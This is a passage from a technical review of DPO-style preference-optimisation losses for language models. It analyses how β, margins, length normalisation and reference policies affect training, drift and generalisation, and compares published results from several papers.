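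chosen: c · ( |g_c|² − g_c·g_r )

rejected: c · ( g_c·g_r − |g_r|² )

where c is the learning rate times the push. The inner product g_c·g_r measures how much the two responses depend on the same weights in the same way. If it is large, lowering the rejected response drags the chosen one down as well.

Suppose that |g_c|² = 1, |g_r|² = 4 and g_c·g_r = 1.5. The chosen response's log-probability then falls by 0.5c and the rejected response's by 2.5c. Δ therefore rises by 2c and the loss decreases, although both responses have become less likely.

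This outcome is common for two reasons. First, rejected responses are rarely entirely wrong, and any correct facts, working or formatting they share with the chosen response add to the overlap. *GAW-PO* cites earlier studies that found the fall to be worst when the two responses differ in only a few tokens. Second, improbable tokens produce larger gradients. For a token with probability p, the gradient at the model's output layer has a total size of 2(1 − p), which is 0.2 at p = 0.9 and 1.98 at p = 0.01. As training makes the rejected response less probable, its gradient tends to grow and have a larger effect on the weights that both responses share.

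A modest fall in log-probability is normal and need not do harm. In an extreme case, *Less is More* (2025), a paper on selecting preference data, trained Mistral-7B for two epochs on 6,000 selected pairs with β = 0.01. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. In the same experiments, models still answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or chaotic tokens.

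Those figures imply an average Δ of about 3,000, roughly 11 times the 275 in the worked example for the same β. They also show a limit of the one-pair formula, which leaves out the effect of other pairs. At Δ = 3,000, βΔ is 30 and the pair itself contributes almost nothing to the update. Updates on other pairs, which change the same weights, probably caused most of the fall in the log-probabilities.

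### Remedies and the settings they leave

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by β and subtracting a constant so that it starts at zero. The result is the centred-softplus loss:

L = (1/β) · log( (1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2 )

The derivative of this loss with respect to Δ is −σ(−βΔ), without the β in front. The initial gradient therefore has magnitude 0.5 for every β, the dead zone disappears, and the model moves steadily further as β falls. The loss values also better reflect how far the model has moved. In the earlier example, the larger movement now gives the lower loss, about −49 for the pair with Δ = 100 at β = 0.001, compared with about −6 for the pair with Δ = 20 at β = 0.1.

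The new loss has the same minimum as the old one, and both β and the learning rate still need choosing. With SGD, training on the new loss with the learning rate multiplied by β should reproduce an ordinary DPO run, and Kruzhilov found no significant difference between the two kinds of run over eight paired seeds on HelpSteer3. The experiments test this equivalence and track how runs develop, but they do not measure whether benchmark scores vary less over a grid of settings. With AdamW at ordinary values of β, the new loss would hardly change the updates, since AdamW already removes the factor of β. The new loss also does not protect against too much movement at low β.

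*GAW-PO* makes DPO penalise rejected tokens less when their gradients overlap with those of chosen responses. Before training, it calculates the inner product of each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the paired chosen response and with the average gradient over all chosen responses. It keeps the larger of the two products, and tokens with high values receive small weights in the loss. The calculation took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run, but is needed only once per starting model and dataset.

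β and the learning rate remain, and *GAW-PO* did measure how results vary with one of them. Where DPO collapsed, the weighted version kept improving, and its average score of 47.8 at β = 0.002 was higher than DPO's at any β in the sweep. All these runs used one learning rate, one model and one dataset.

Much of the stability came from simply weakening the penalty on rejected tokens. When every rejected token had the same weight of 0.489, the average score at β = 0.002 was still 45.7, and random weights gave 44.5. This could help because an equal fall in both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged in ordinary DPO, but with a weight of 0.489, the rejected response's log-probability has to fall more than twice as far as the chosen one's before the loss improves.

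The headline comparison in *GAW-PO* is weaker evidence than the sweep. At β = 0.1, the method leads DPO by 0.97 points (41.99 to 41.02), but it used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ while DPO used 2 × 10⁻⁶, so some of that small lead may come from the learning rate.

Another group of methods adjusts β during training. *β-DPO* (2024) starts from the observation that the best value depends on the data. In tests with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, raising β lowered the win rate when the two responses were close in quality and raised it when they were far apart. β-DPO therefore calculates a new β for each batch:

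β = β₀ · [ 1 + α · (M − M₀) ]

Here β₀ is the starting value, M is the average of β₀Δ over the batch, M₀ is a baseline for M, and α sets how strongly β responds. A filter with its own setting, ρ, limits the influence of outlying pairs. Liao and colleagues fix β₀ at 0.1 but search over four values of α and six of ρ. This gives 24 combinations at each learning rate, eight times as many as the three for DPO, even though the method is meant to reduce the dependence on β.

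ε-DPO, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2025, adjusts β separately for each pair. It checks how the model's preference for the chosen response would change under a slightly smaller or larger β, and then uses β/(1 + ε), β(1 + ε) or β itself. The base β and ε remain as settings. Liao and colleagues fixed the first at 0.01 and tried three values of the second, so the search was no larger than DPO's.

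Liao and colleagues tuned every baseline and reported its best score for each of four starting models. On AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, ε-DPO beat DPO by 6 to 9 points with all four. β-DPO beat DPO with three and lost to it by 3 points with the fourth. These are peak scores, so they don't show how much either method's score drops when α, ρ or ε is poorly chosen.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) learns a distribution of β values during training. This adds a second learning rate, for the distribution's parameters, and the paper reports results at three values of it. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO won 75% of comparisons with its SFT model. MixDPO with a gamma distribution won between 46% and 61%, depending on the new learning rate, and with a log-normal distribution it won between 73% and 77%. Learning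 β did not remove the sensitivity to hyperparameters, and in the gamma version it made the results both worse and more variable.

*MixDPO* also shows how uncertain such comparisons are. Its headline gain of 11.2 points over DPO comes from a table in which DPO, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, has a win rate of 51.1% on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. In a fuller table in the same paper, apparently for the same settings, DPO's win rate is 58.7% and the gain is 5.3 points.

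RMiPO, the method that Liao and colleagues propose, leaves β fixed and adapts the target margin γ in a loss like SimPO's. The signal is pointwise mutual information, log[ π(y | x) / π(y) ], which measures how much more probable a response becomes when the model sees the prompt. Subtracting the rejected response's value from the chosen one's gives a difference D, and the margin for the pair is

γ = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) · e^(−max(0, D))

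With the two bounds set to 0.3 and 1.6, the margin is 1.6 for a pair with D at or below zero, 0.78 at D = 1, and 0.36 at D = 3. Pairs that the model already separates therefore need a smaller margin, and training concentrates on the others.

Liao and colleagues justify adapting γ instead of β by arguing that β only rescales the gradient and cannot change where training converges. They cancel the β in front of σ but overlook the one inside it. Take two pairs whose log-probability gaps are 1 and 5, with γ = 0. The first pair's gradient weight is 1.3 times the second's at β = 0.1, and about 2,600 times at β = 2. Changing β therefore changes which pairs dominate the gradient, which generally changes the final model.

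Liao and colleagues describe RMiPO as needing no manual tuning, but it still has β, γ_min and γ_max, which they fix at 2.0, 0.3 and 1.6. The two γ bounds match the ends of the range they searched for SimPO. If these values served all four starting models, as the published settings suggest, that is better evidence of robustness than a best score from a long search. It does not show how RMiPO performs at another β, and they acknowledge that the method relies on a reasonable one. They say that RMiPO's performance degrades more gently than that of fixed-margin methods when β is badly chosen, but the benchmark tables show RMiPO at only one β. Its length-controlled win rates are within 0.6 points of those of SimPER, which has no coefficients, and this difference is well inside the benchmark's sampling error.

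## What length normalisation, the reference policy and the target margin change

Most of the remedies above keep the quantity at the centre of DPO, the log-ratio of a whole response, and adjust the settings or weights around it. LN-DPO and SimPO change the quantity itself. With |y| for the number of tokens in a response, the three losses for one pair are

DPO: L = −log σ( β log[ π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ] − β log[ π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ] )

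LN-DPO: L = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) log[ π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ] − (β/|y_r|) log[ π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ] )

SimPO: L = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) log π(y_c | x) − (β/|y_r|) log π(y_r | x) − γ )

Here γ is SimPO's target margin. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced the third loss in *SimPO*. They also tested the second loss, as did Ahrabian and colleagues at about the same time.

### How length enters the loss

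A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so it grows with length even when the change per token stays the same. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1, a 50-token response has a log-ratio of 5 and a 300-token response has a log-ratio of 30. Dividing each log-ratio by the response's length gives 0.1 for both.

If these two responses form a pair and the longer one is chosen, the DPO margin at β = 0.1 is 2.5 and the implied probability that the chosen response wins is 0.92, even though the model has only made the tokens of both responses more likely by the same amount. Under LN-DPO the margin is zero and the probability stays at 0.5. When chosen responses tend to be longer, as in many datasets, DPO can therefore reduce its loss partly through length alone. Long responses also dominate DPO's updates, because every token adds a term to the gradient.

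The reference policy partly protects DPO from differences in response length. At an average log-probability of −1 per token, the 50-token and 300-token responses have totals of −50 and −300, and subtracting the reference's totals cancels this difference at the start of training. SimPO has no reference to subtract, so it depends much more on the division by length. When Meng and colleagues removed the division from SimPO, the models wrote long, repetitive text, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for a Mistral-7B model that they had fine-tuned themselves (Mistral-Base) and from 32.1% to 19.1% for the publicly released chat model (Mistral-Instruct).

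Adding length normalisation to DPO (LN-DPO) raised the win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% for Mistral-Base but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% for Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues point to the preference data, in which chosen responses were clearly longer than rejected ones for Mistral-Base but similar in length for Mistral-Instruct. Comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses takes minutes and is a sensible first step in choosing between DPO and LN-DPO.

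Length normalisation also does not guarantee short answers. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's answers were about 26% longer than DPO's for Mistral-Base, but slightly shorter for a Llama 3 chat model.

### Why β values are not comparable

In SimPO and LN-DPO, β multiplies a per-token average, while in DPO it multiplies a sum over tokens, so their β must be divided by the response length to compare it with DPO's. SimPO's β = 2 is 20 times DPO's original default of 0.1, but for a 200-token response it acts like a DPO β of 0.01, a tenth of that default. For a 250-token response, LN-DPO would need β = 25 to act like DPO's 0.1.

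The usual values therefore let the policy change much more under the normalised methods. For an implied win probability of 0.95, DPO at β = 0.1 needs the chosen and rejected log-ratios to differ by about 29. LN-DPO at β = 2 needs a difference of 1.47 per token, which is 294 over 200 tokens. Few runs reach that difference, but the gradient that widens it fades much later than in DPO.

The conversion is only approximate, because β = 2 acts like 0.04 for a 50-token response and 0.004 for a 500-token one. A β that works well on one dataset may therefore be wrong for another with longer or shorter responses. Ahrabian and colleagues found that SimPO did best at lower values of β than its developers recommend, and they suspect this is due to a difference in average training length.

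This also complicates comparisons of robustness. Ahrabian and colleagues searched β from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO, from 1.0 to 3.5 for LN-DPO and from 1.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. For 200-token responses, the LN-DPO range is equivalent to a DPO β of 0.005 to 0.0175, which overlaps only the bottom of the DPO range. DPO's highest value is 50 times its lowest, compared with 3.5 times for LN-DPO and 2.5 times for SimPO. Some of the extra variation among DPO runs could come from this wider range.

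### The reference policy as a margin for each pair

LN-DPO and SimPO are closer relatives than their formulas suggest. Splitting each log-ratio in the LN-DPO loss into a difference of logarithms, and collecting the reference terms, turns the expression inside σ into

(β/|y_c|) log π(y_c | x) − (β/|y_r|) log π(y_r | x) − γ_pair

γ_pair = β · [ log π_ref(y_c | x) / |y_c| − log π_ref(y_r | x) / |y_r| ]

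This is SimPO with a margin that the reference policy sets separately for each pair. If the reference gives the chosen response an average log-probability of −0.8 per token and the rejected one −1.0, the margin at β = 2 is 0.4. The formula that Ahrabian and colleagues print for this margin leaves out β and would give 0.2. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes β.

Unlike SimPO's γ, this margin can be negative. If the reference model gives the rejected response a higher average log-probability, LN-DPO can count the pair as correctly ranked even when the trained model does the same, provided the gap is smaller. The same can happen with DPO. Meng and colleagues found that, among the training pairs a DPO model ranked correctly by its own loss, almost half still had a higher average log-probability for the rejected response. DPO already contains a margin for each pair, which may explain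 why adding a fixed γ did not help. The win rate hardly changed for Mistral-Base and fell by almost 4 points for Mistral-Instruct.

*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference policy, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. This explains why SimPO has no reference term, but not why its margin is positive. A uniform policy gives every response the same average log-probability, so γ_pair would be zero. SimPO adds γ separately, and the user has to choose its value.

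Ahrabian and colleagues argue that setting a margin for each pair could make LN-DPO less prone to overfitting and less sensitive to wrong labels. LN-DPO's target gap is large where the reference policy's gap is already large, so training should concentrate on "easy" pairs and put less weight on close or mislabelled ones. The table shows two pairs that test this reasoning, with β = 2 for both methods and γ = 1 for SimPO. The push is the gradient weight before the first update, without the common factor β. The last two columns give the change in the per-token gap needed to bring the implied win probability to 0.95.

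| Reference's per-token gap, chosen minus rejected | LN-DPO push | SimPO push | LN-DPO change needed | SimPO change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.47 | 1.77 |
| −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.47 | 2.17 |

SimPO gives the most weight to the pair where the reference policy disagrees with the label. This is harmful if the label is wrong, so the argument has some merit as a comparison with SimPO. But LN-DPO initially weights both pairs equally, so it does not favour easy pairs in absolute terms. And if the label is right, the model can learn most from the pair where the reference policy disagrees with the label.

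The benefit therefore depends on whether the reference's disagreement with a label is a sign that the label is bad. In the datasets commonly used with SimPO, it seems not to be. Fan and colleagues computed the gap under the starting model for four of these datasets and found a median of zero in all four, which means the model ranked about half the pairs against their labels. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the reference's gap fluctuated at random during training. In these datasets, one model wrote both responses and a separate reward model ranked them, so there is little reason to expect the first model's probabilities to match the labels. They may match better when the chosen responses come from a different source. Ahrabian and colleagues did not test the argument by flipping labels.

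Other methods adapt the margin in the opposite direction. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, the margin is smaller for pairs to which the reference policy gives higher probabilities. RMiPO, discussed above, also uses smaller margins for pairs the model already separates. There are reasonable arguments for both directions, so only experiments can show which is better.

### Drift without a reference policy

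Dropping the reference policy saves compute. Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less running time and 10% less memory use for SimPO than for a standard DPO implementation, though DPO can match the memory saving by computing the reference policy's log-probabilities beforehand. But SimPO's loss has no term involving the starting model, so it doesn't limit how far the trained model drifts.

Suppose the chosen response's average log-probability falls from −0.8 to −3.0 and the rejected one's from −1.0 to −5.0. The probability of a typical token in the chosen response falls from 0.45 to 0.05, which would ruin the model's writing. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the SimPO loss still falls from 1.04 to 0.05.

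However, including a reference in the loss is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The same change would reduce the LN-DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.03. The reference enters only as a constant for each pair, as the identity above shows, so LN-DPO also cannot penalise a fall in likelihood that both responses share. The reference does determine how much each pair's gap must change before the gradient becomes small. For a pair with a reference gap of −1, reaching a probability of 0.95 still requires a change of 1.47 per token under LN-DPO, but 2.97 under SimPO.

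Meng and colleagues reply that drift stays small in practice, and they measured a fairly low KL divergence for SimPO. They credit small learning rates, varied training data and large models' tendency to learn new things without forgetting old ones. Their runs also last a single epoch, which limits drift much as early stopping would. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs but accept that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates. In the experiments of Ahrabian and colleagues, the best SimPO run diverged more than the best LN-DPO run but less than the best DPO one.

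The reply emphasises the learning rate. After users reported that the released SimPO models had become worse at maths and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues retrained the Llama 3 chat model at three learning rates. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
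| SimPO, 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the chat score by 9 points but lowered the maths score by almost 20. Anyone who tuned on chat scores alone would have picked the model that was much worse at maths. In a similar test with Gemma 2, results hardly changed between 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶, so the safe range depends on the starting model.

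DPO's reference policy did not reliably prevent this kind of forgetting. In the main experiments, GSM8K scores after DPO and SimPO were within a point of each other for Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Instruct, and both methods lowered Llama-3-Instruct's score by about 18 points. In the other two settings, SimPO scored 5 and 7 points lower than DPO. The reference policy may therefore help somewhat, but less than a careful choice of learning rate.

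Adding an SFT term anchors the model more strongly by directly rewarding it for keeping the chosen responses probable. With labels from a better reward model, adding this term to SimPO raised the GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 but cut the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. The term also adds another coefficient to tune.

### Why β and γ are hard to set

The ratio γ/β is the per-token gap at which SimPO's implied win probability reaches 0.5, so the same γ means different things at different values of β. These are the settings that Meng and colleagues chose after tuning:

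| Setting | β | γ | γ/β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better reward model | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

A ratio of 0.80 means the chosen response's typical token must be 2.2 times as probable as the rejected one's. At 0.12, the factor is only 1.13. Setting γ to zero lowered Mistral-Base's AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.7 points but Mistral-Instruct's by only 1.2, probably because Mistral-Instruct's best margin was already close to zero.

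Accuracy on held-out preference pairs is a poor guide to choosing the target margin γ. Meng and colleagues found that this accuracy kept rising as γ increased, while the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell. Tuning γ, like tuning β in DPO, therefore requires generating and grading text.

Fan and colleagues offer an explanation for the difficulty. Let d be the per-token gap, the chosen response's average log-probability minus the rejected one's. The strength of SimPO's push on a pair is

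β · [ 1 − σ(βd − γ) ]

With γ = 0, raising β from 5 to 10 more than doubles the push on a pair with d = −0.5, from 4.6 to 9.9. For a pair with d = +0.5, the push drops from 0.38 to 0.07. A larger β thus strengthens training on pairs that the model ranks wrongly and nearly eliminates the push on pairs that it already ranks well. The net effect depends on how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains. Changing γ shifts the value of d at which the push fades.

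Their experiment on γ is less convincing. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs with small and large differences between the responses. On the small-difference pairs, the win rate was 49.5% at γ = 1 and 3.2% at γ = 6, while on the large-difference pairs it stayed between 30% and 32%. They conclude that sensitivity to γ depends on the data. But they used β = 2 for the small-difference pairs and β = 10 for the large-difference pairs, so γ = 6 meant a per-token gap of 3 for the former and 0.6 for the latter. The difference in β alone might explain the result.

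### ξ-DPO: one threshold from a quantile

ξ-DPO replaces β and γ with one threshold, ξ (the Greek letter xi). If a_c and a_r are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, the method calculates a relative gap

m = (a_c − a_r) / |a_c + a_r|

and minimises

L = [ LeakyReLU(ξ − m) ]²

β cancels because it would multiply both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The relative gap always lies between −1 and 1, and is 0.11 for averages of −0.8 and −1.0. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero, so a pair whose gap already exceeds ξ has almost no effect on training. Without LeakyReLU, the squared loss would pull such pairs back towards ξ. In one test, removing it lowered the win rate from 57.5% to 21.7%.

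One can set ξ without any training runs by computing m for every training pair with the starting model and taking a high quantile of the values. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile for what they call low-gap data, where a strong reward model chose between responses of similar quality, and the 99.9th for high-gap data from a weaker reward model.

| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (%) | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | ξ-DPO |
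|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 20.3 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better reward model | 51.9 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 75.4 |

AlphaDPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, adds a term to SimPO's margin that depends on how far the model has moved from the reference on each pair, so it brings back the reference policy and adds a coefficient, α. ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 2 to 3 points in all four settings, using one value of ξ while SimPO was tuned over 24 combinations of β and γ. On a database-query task, however, ξ-DPO answered 69.0% correctly and SimPO 68.7% without retuning, so SimPO's two coefficients were not a problem there.

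The choice of quantile made little difference within the recommended ranges. Win rates stayed between 56.4% and 57.5% from the 90th to the 95th percentile on low-gap data, and between 32.4% and 33.2% from the 97th to the 99.9th on high-gap data. The method can fail badly outside these ranges. Using the 99.9th percentile on the low-gap Llama 3 data produced repetitive text and a win rate of 19.2%, below the untrained model's 24.0%. Using too low a quantile, the 95th percentile, on the high-gap Mistral data lowered the win rate by about 4 points.

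The choice of ξ therefore depends on classifying the dataset correctly, which cannot be done from the measured gaps alone. The two Llama 3 datasets have almost the same gap distribution, with 95th percentiles of 0.33 and 0.35, yet Fan and colleagues classify the first as high-gap and the second as low-gap, and set ξ to 0.90 and 0.35 respectively. They also classify the Mistral data as high-gap, although its gaps are the smallest of the three. In practice the category is based on the strength of the reward model, so it is unclear how to classify data with human labels or a mixture of sources. The cautious choice would be to start with the 95th percentile, where a mistake does less harm.

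The learning rate also still has to be chosen. Fan and colleagues took theirs from AlphaDPO's settings, using a different value for each model family. Trying four learning rates with ξ-DPO takes four runs if the category is clear and eight if it is not. With SimPO it takes 96, because each learning rate is tried with 24 combinations of β and γ.

### SimPER: no coefficients in the loss

SimPER's loss is p_r − p_c, where p_r and p_c are the geometric mean token probabilities of the rejected and chosen responses. The gradient with respect to each response's average token log-probability is equal in size to that response's p. It therefore shrinks as the rejected response becomes less probable, from 0.5 at p_r = 0.5 to 0.05 at p_r = 0.05. In SimPO, the gradient for the rejected response can't shrink separately, because the gradients for the two averages are always equal in size. In *SimPER*, Xiao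 and colleagues report that the chosen responses lost less probability than under SimPO at any of the settings they compared. A drawback of SimPER is that the gradient is also small for a chosen response with low probability.

On AlpacaEval 2, SimPER beat SimPO by 0.9 to 5.7 points in four settings. Its lead was larger on the maths benchmark GSM8K, where it scored 51.0 against SimPO's 31.5 with Llama-3-Base, and 68.6 against 50.7 with Llama-3-Instruct. The AlpacaEval 2 scores for SimPO and the other baselines are identical to those Meng and colleagues published, so differences between the two groups' setups may explain part of SimPER's lead on that benchmark.

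Length normalisation again improved results in ablations. Without it, Llama-3-Base's score fell from 51.0 to 44.3 on GSM8K and from 62.6 to 46.9 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Adding a reference policy also lowered most scores, with GSM8K falling to 45.2.

In a sensitivity test, Xiao and colleagues compare SimPER with SimPO at several values of γ, and SimPO's MT-Bench scores vary considerably with γ. This shows the advantage of having no γ. It doesn't show how SimPER responds to the learning rate, because they report only the best of the four rates they tried.

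A replication suggests that the learning rate could matter a great deal. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-Instruct with SimPER at a single learning rate, 6 × 10⁻⁷, and got a win rate of 24.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with the published 37.8%. Differences in evaluation probably explain only a little of this gap, since SimPO scored only 2 points below its published result in the same setting. Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to SimPER's lack of a margin. But Liao and colleagues, who tuned every baseline, found that SimPER performed almost as well as their own method, RMiPO, which has a margin. A poorly suited learning rate in Fan and colleagues' run would fit both results. Running SimPER at all four rates on the Mistral data would test this explanation.

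## How preference-trained models behave on prompts unlike their training data

DPO, LN-DPO, SimPO and SimPER are offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset of preference pairs. Their losses depend only on the probabilities of the responses in that dataset. Training still changes the model's answers to other prompts, because the same weights produce every answer.

The first-order formula for a single update, which earlier explained why chosen responses can become less probable, also covers this case. Let g′ be the gradient of the log-probability of some response to a new prompt. An SGD update on a training pair changes that log-probability by roughly

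c · ( g′·g_c − g′·g_r )

where c is again the learning rate times the push, and g_c and g_r are the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses. The new response becomes more probable if it depends on the weights in the same way as the chosen response more than as the rejected one. With g′·g_c = 0.8 and g′·g_r = 0.3, its log-probability rises by 0.5c.

If the chosen responses in the training data are both more accurate and longer than the rejected ones, the update favours both accuracy and length on new prompts, because the loss cannot distinguish between them. This does little harm where longer answers tend to be better, but it does harm in domains where people want short ones. A reference policy gives little protection, because DPO computes its log-ratios only for the training pairs, so the model can drift far from the reference on other prompts without affecting the loss.

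PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) are online methods, which train on fresh responses scored by a reward model. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. In both methods, the KL penalty applies to the responses the model generates, so it penalises drift towards responses that appear in no preference pair. The reward model can score responses to any prompt, so developers can add training prompts that have no preference data. If they add none, online methods, like offline ones, affect responses to new prompts only through the shared weights.

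### What the theory says about missing responses

Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that PPO was better than DPO, partly because DPO can favour responses outside its data, as in their three-response example above. That example requires a preference with no noise and an unlimited error in the reward for the third response. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) removed both conditions. They assumed that DPO estimates rewards almost correctly for responses the reference policy produces, and proved that the trained model can still do arbitrarily badly on the RLHF objective.

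Suppose again that there are three responses and the reference model gives the third zero probability. If β is 0.1 and DPO's implied reward is 0.01 too low for each of the first two, their probabilities are e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, times what they should be. The missing 9.5% goes to the third response, about which the data contain no information. This error does not change the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the first two rewards.

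The general result uses a coverage constant C, an upper limit on the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). If the limit holds for every possible policy, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most on the order of C·√ε, where ε is the average squared error of its implied reward. For online RLHF, the limit has to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The KL penalty, with coefficient β, keeps the policy within a divergence of 2R/β if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R.

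A real language model gives every response some probability, so the coverage constant C is finite even for DPO, but it can be extremely large. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.1, a policy that always writes that response has a probability ratio of 10^100. Song and colleagues note that the constant for online methods can also be very large. Their theorems therefore give online training a guarantee that is never worse than DPO's and may be much better, but they don't show how much the difference matters in practice. The theorems also assume that training and test prompts come from the same distribution and address only gaps in the coverage of responses, so they don't directly apply to a model that trains on Reddit posts and then summarises news.

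HyPO keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on freshly sampled responses, which need no labels. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, adding the penalty reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. The penalty's coefficient, λ, is an additional setting to tune.

A model can still give good answers where training data are missing. In another of their examples, a response's score is the inner product of two weights with two features. The features are (1, 0) for the first response, (½, ½) for the second and (0, 1) for the third. With both weights at 1, each response has a probability of one third. Suppose the second response is labelled as better than the first, and training moves the weights to (0, 2). The probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The third response is now the most probable, although it was not in the training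 data, and even the chosen response has become less probable. The model has extrapolated correctly if the third response is the best, but the same data would produce the same weights if it were the worst. New prompts present the same problem, and only testing can show whether the model has extrapolated correctly.

### How well DPO's implied reward transfers

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) rates RLHF's out-of-distribution generalisation as strong, on the grounds that a separate reward model can learn general preferences and apply them to new data. A DPO model also defines a reward, β log(π/π_ref), so one can test this claim without generating text by measuring how often that reward is higher for the response people preferred.

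Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implied reward with ordinary reward models. They trained three language models on each of three preference datasets and tested each trained model on its training dataset and five others. The two kinds of reward were about equally good on the training dataset, where the ordinary reward model was ahead in 52% of the runs. On the other datasets, the ordinary reward model was ahead in over 90%.

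On new data, the explicit reward models were more accurate than DPO's implied reward by an average of about 3 points over the nine combinations of model and dataset, with a range of 1 to 5. Changing the dataset had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by about 10 points for the explicit models and 13 for DPO's implied reward, so a separate reward model removes only a small part of the loss. But with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, DPO's reward transferred slightly better than the explicit model from one set of chatbot conversations to two other general datasets.

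To isolate the effect of new prompts, Lin and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles judged by the same annotators. DPO's reward was again less accurate than the explicit reward. In another experiment, a DPO model generated eight responses to each of a set of new prompts, then trained on pairs of the best and worst responses as scored by one of the two rewards. After two such rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with DPO's own.

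The settings came from a grid search on one dataset, scored by accuracy on that same dataset. Across 12 DPO configurations of the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, this accuracy ranged from 78.1% to 80.5%. That 2.4-point range is wider than the explicit reward's 1-to-2-point lead on new data for the same model, so different settings could have changed some of the comparisons.

Ranking two given responses is a different task from writing a good one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) treats them separately, and notes that a factor may explain why DPO and RLHF produce different language models without explaining why their rewards differ in accuracy.

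### Six training methods on a new domain

Karouzos and colleagues evaluated the answers that models wrote. They tested shifts from Reddit posts to news and from engineering to cooking questions. They also ran a safety test in which models trained on prompts about cybercrime responded to prompts about violence and physical harm. They compared DPO, KTO, PPO, GRPO, ORPO and plain SFT. ORPO has no reference policy and adds a preference term to the SFT loss.

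All the models started from pre-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-3-7B. For the results below, both SFT and preference optimisation used only Reddit data. The scores are win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-5-nano as the judge.

| Method | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | Gap | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 2.6 |
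| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 43.1 | 39.0 | 4.1 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | 40.7 | 41.7 | −1.0 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 | 40.9 | 39.6 | 1.2 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 | 67.3 | 54.0 | 13.3 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 | 48.2 | 41.7 | 6.5 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 | 51.1 | 42.8 | 8.3 |

With Llama, DPO and GRPO score nearly the same on news, at 58.1% and 58.8%, but GRPO scores 27 points lower than DPO on Reddit posts. DPO's generalisation gap is therefore more than eight times GRPO's, and Karouzos and colleagues describe DPO as generalising poorly. Neither method has a clear advantage on news, but DPO is the better choice for a model that needs to handle both kinds of text.

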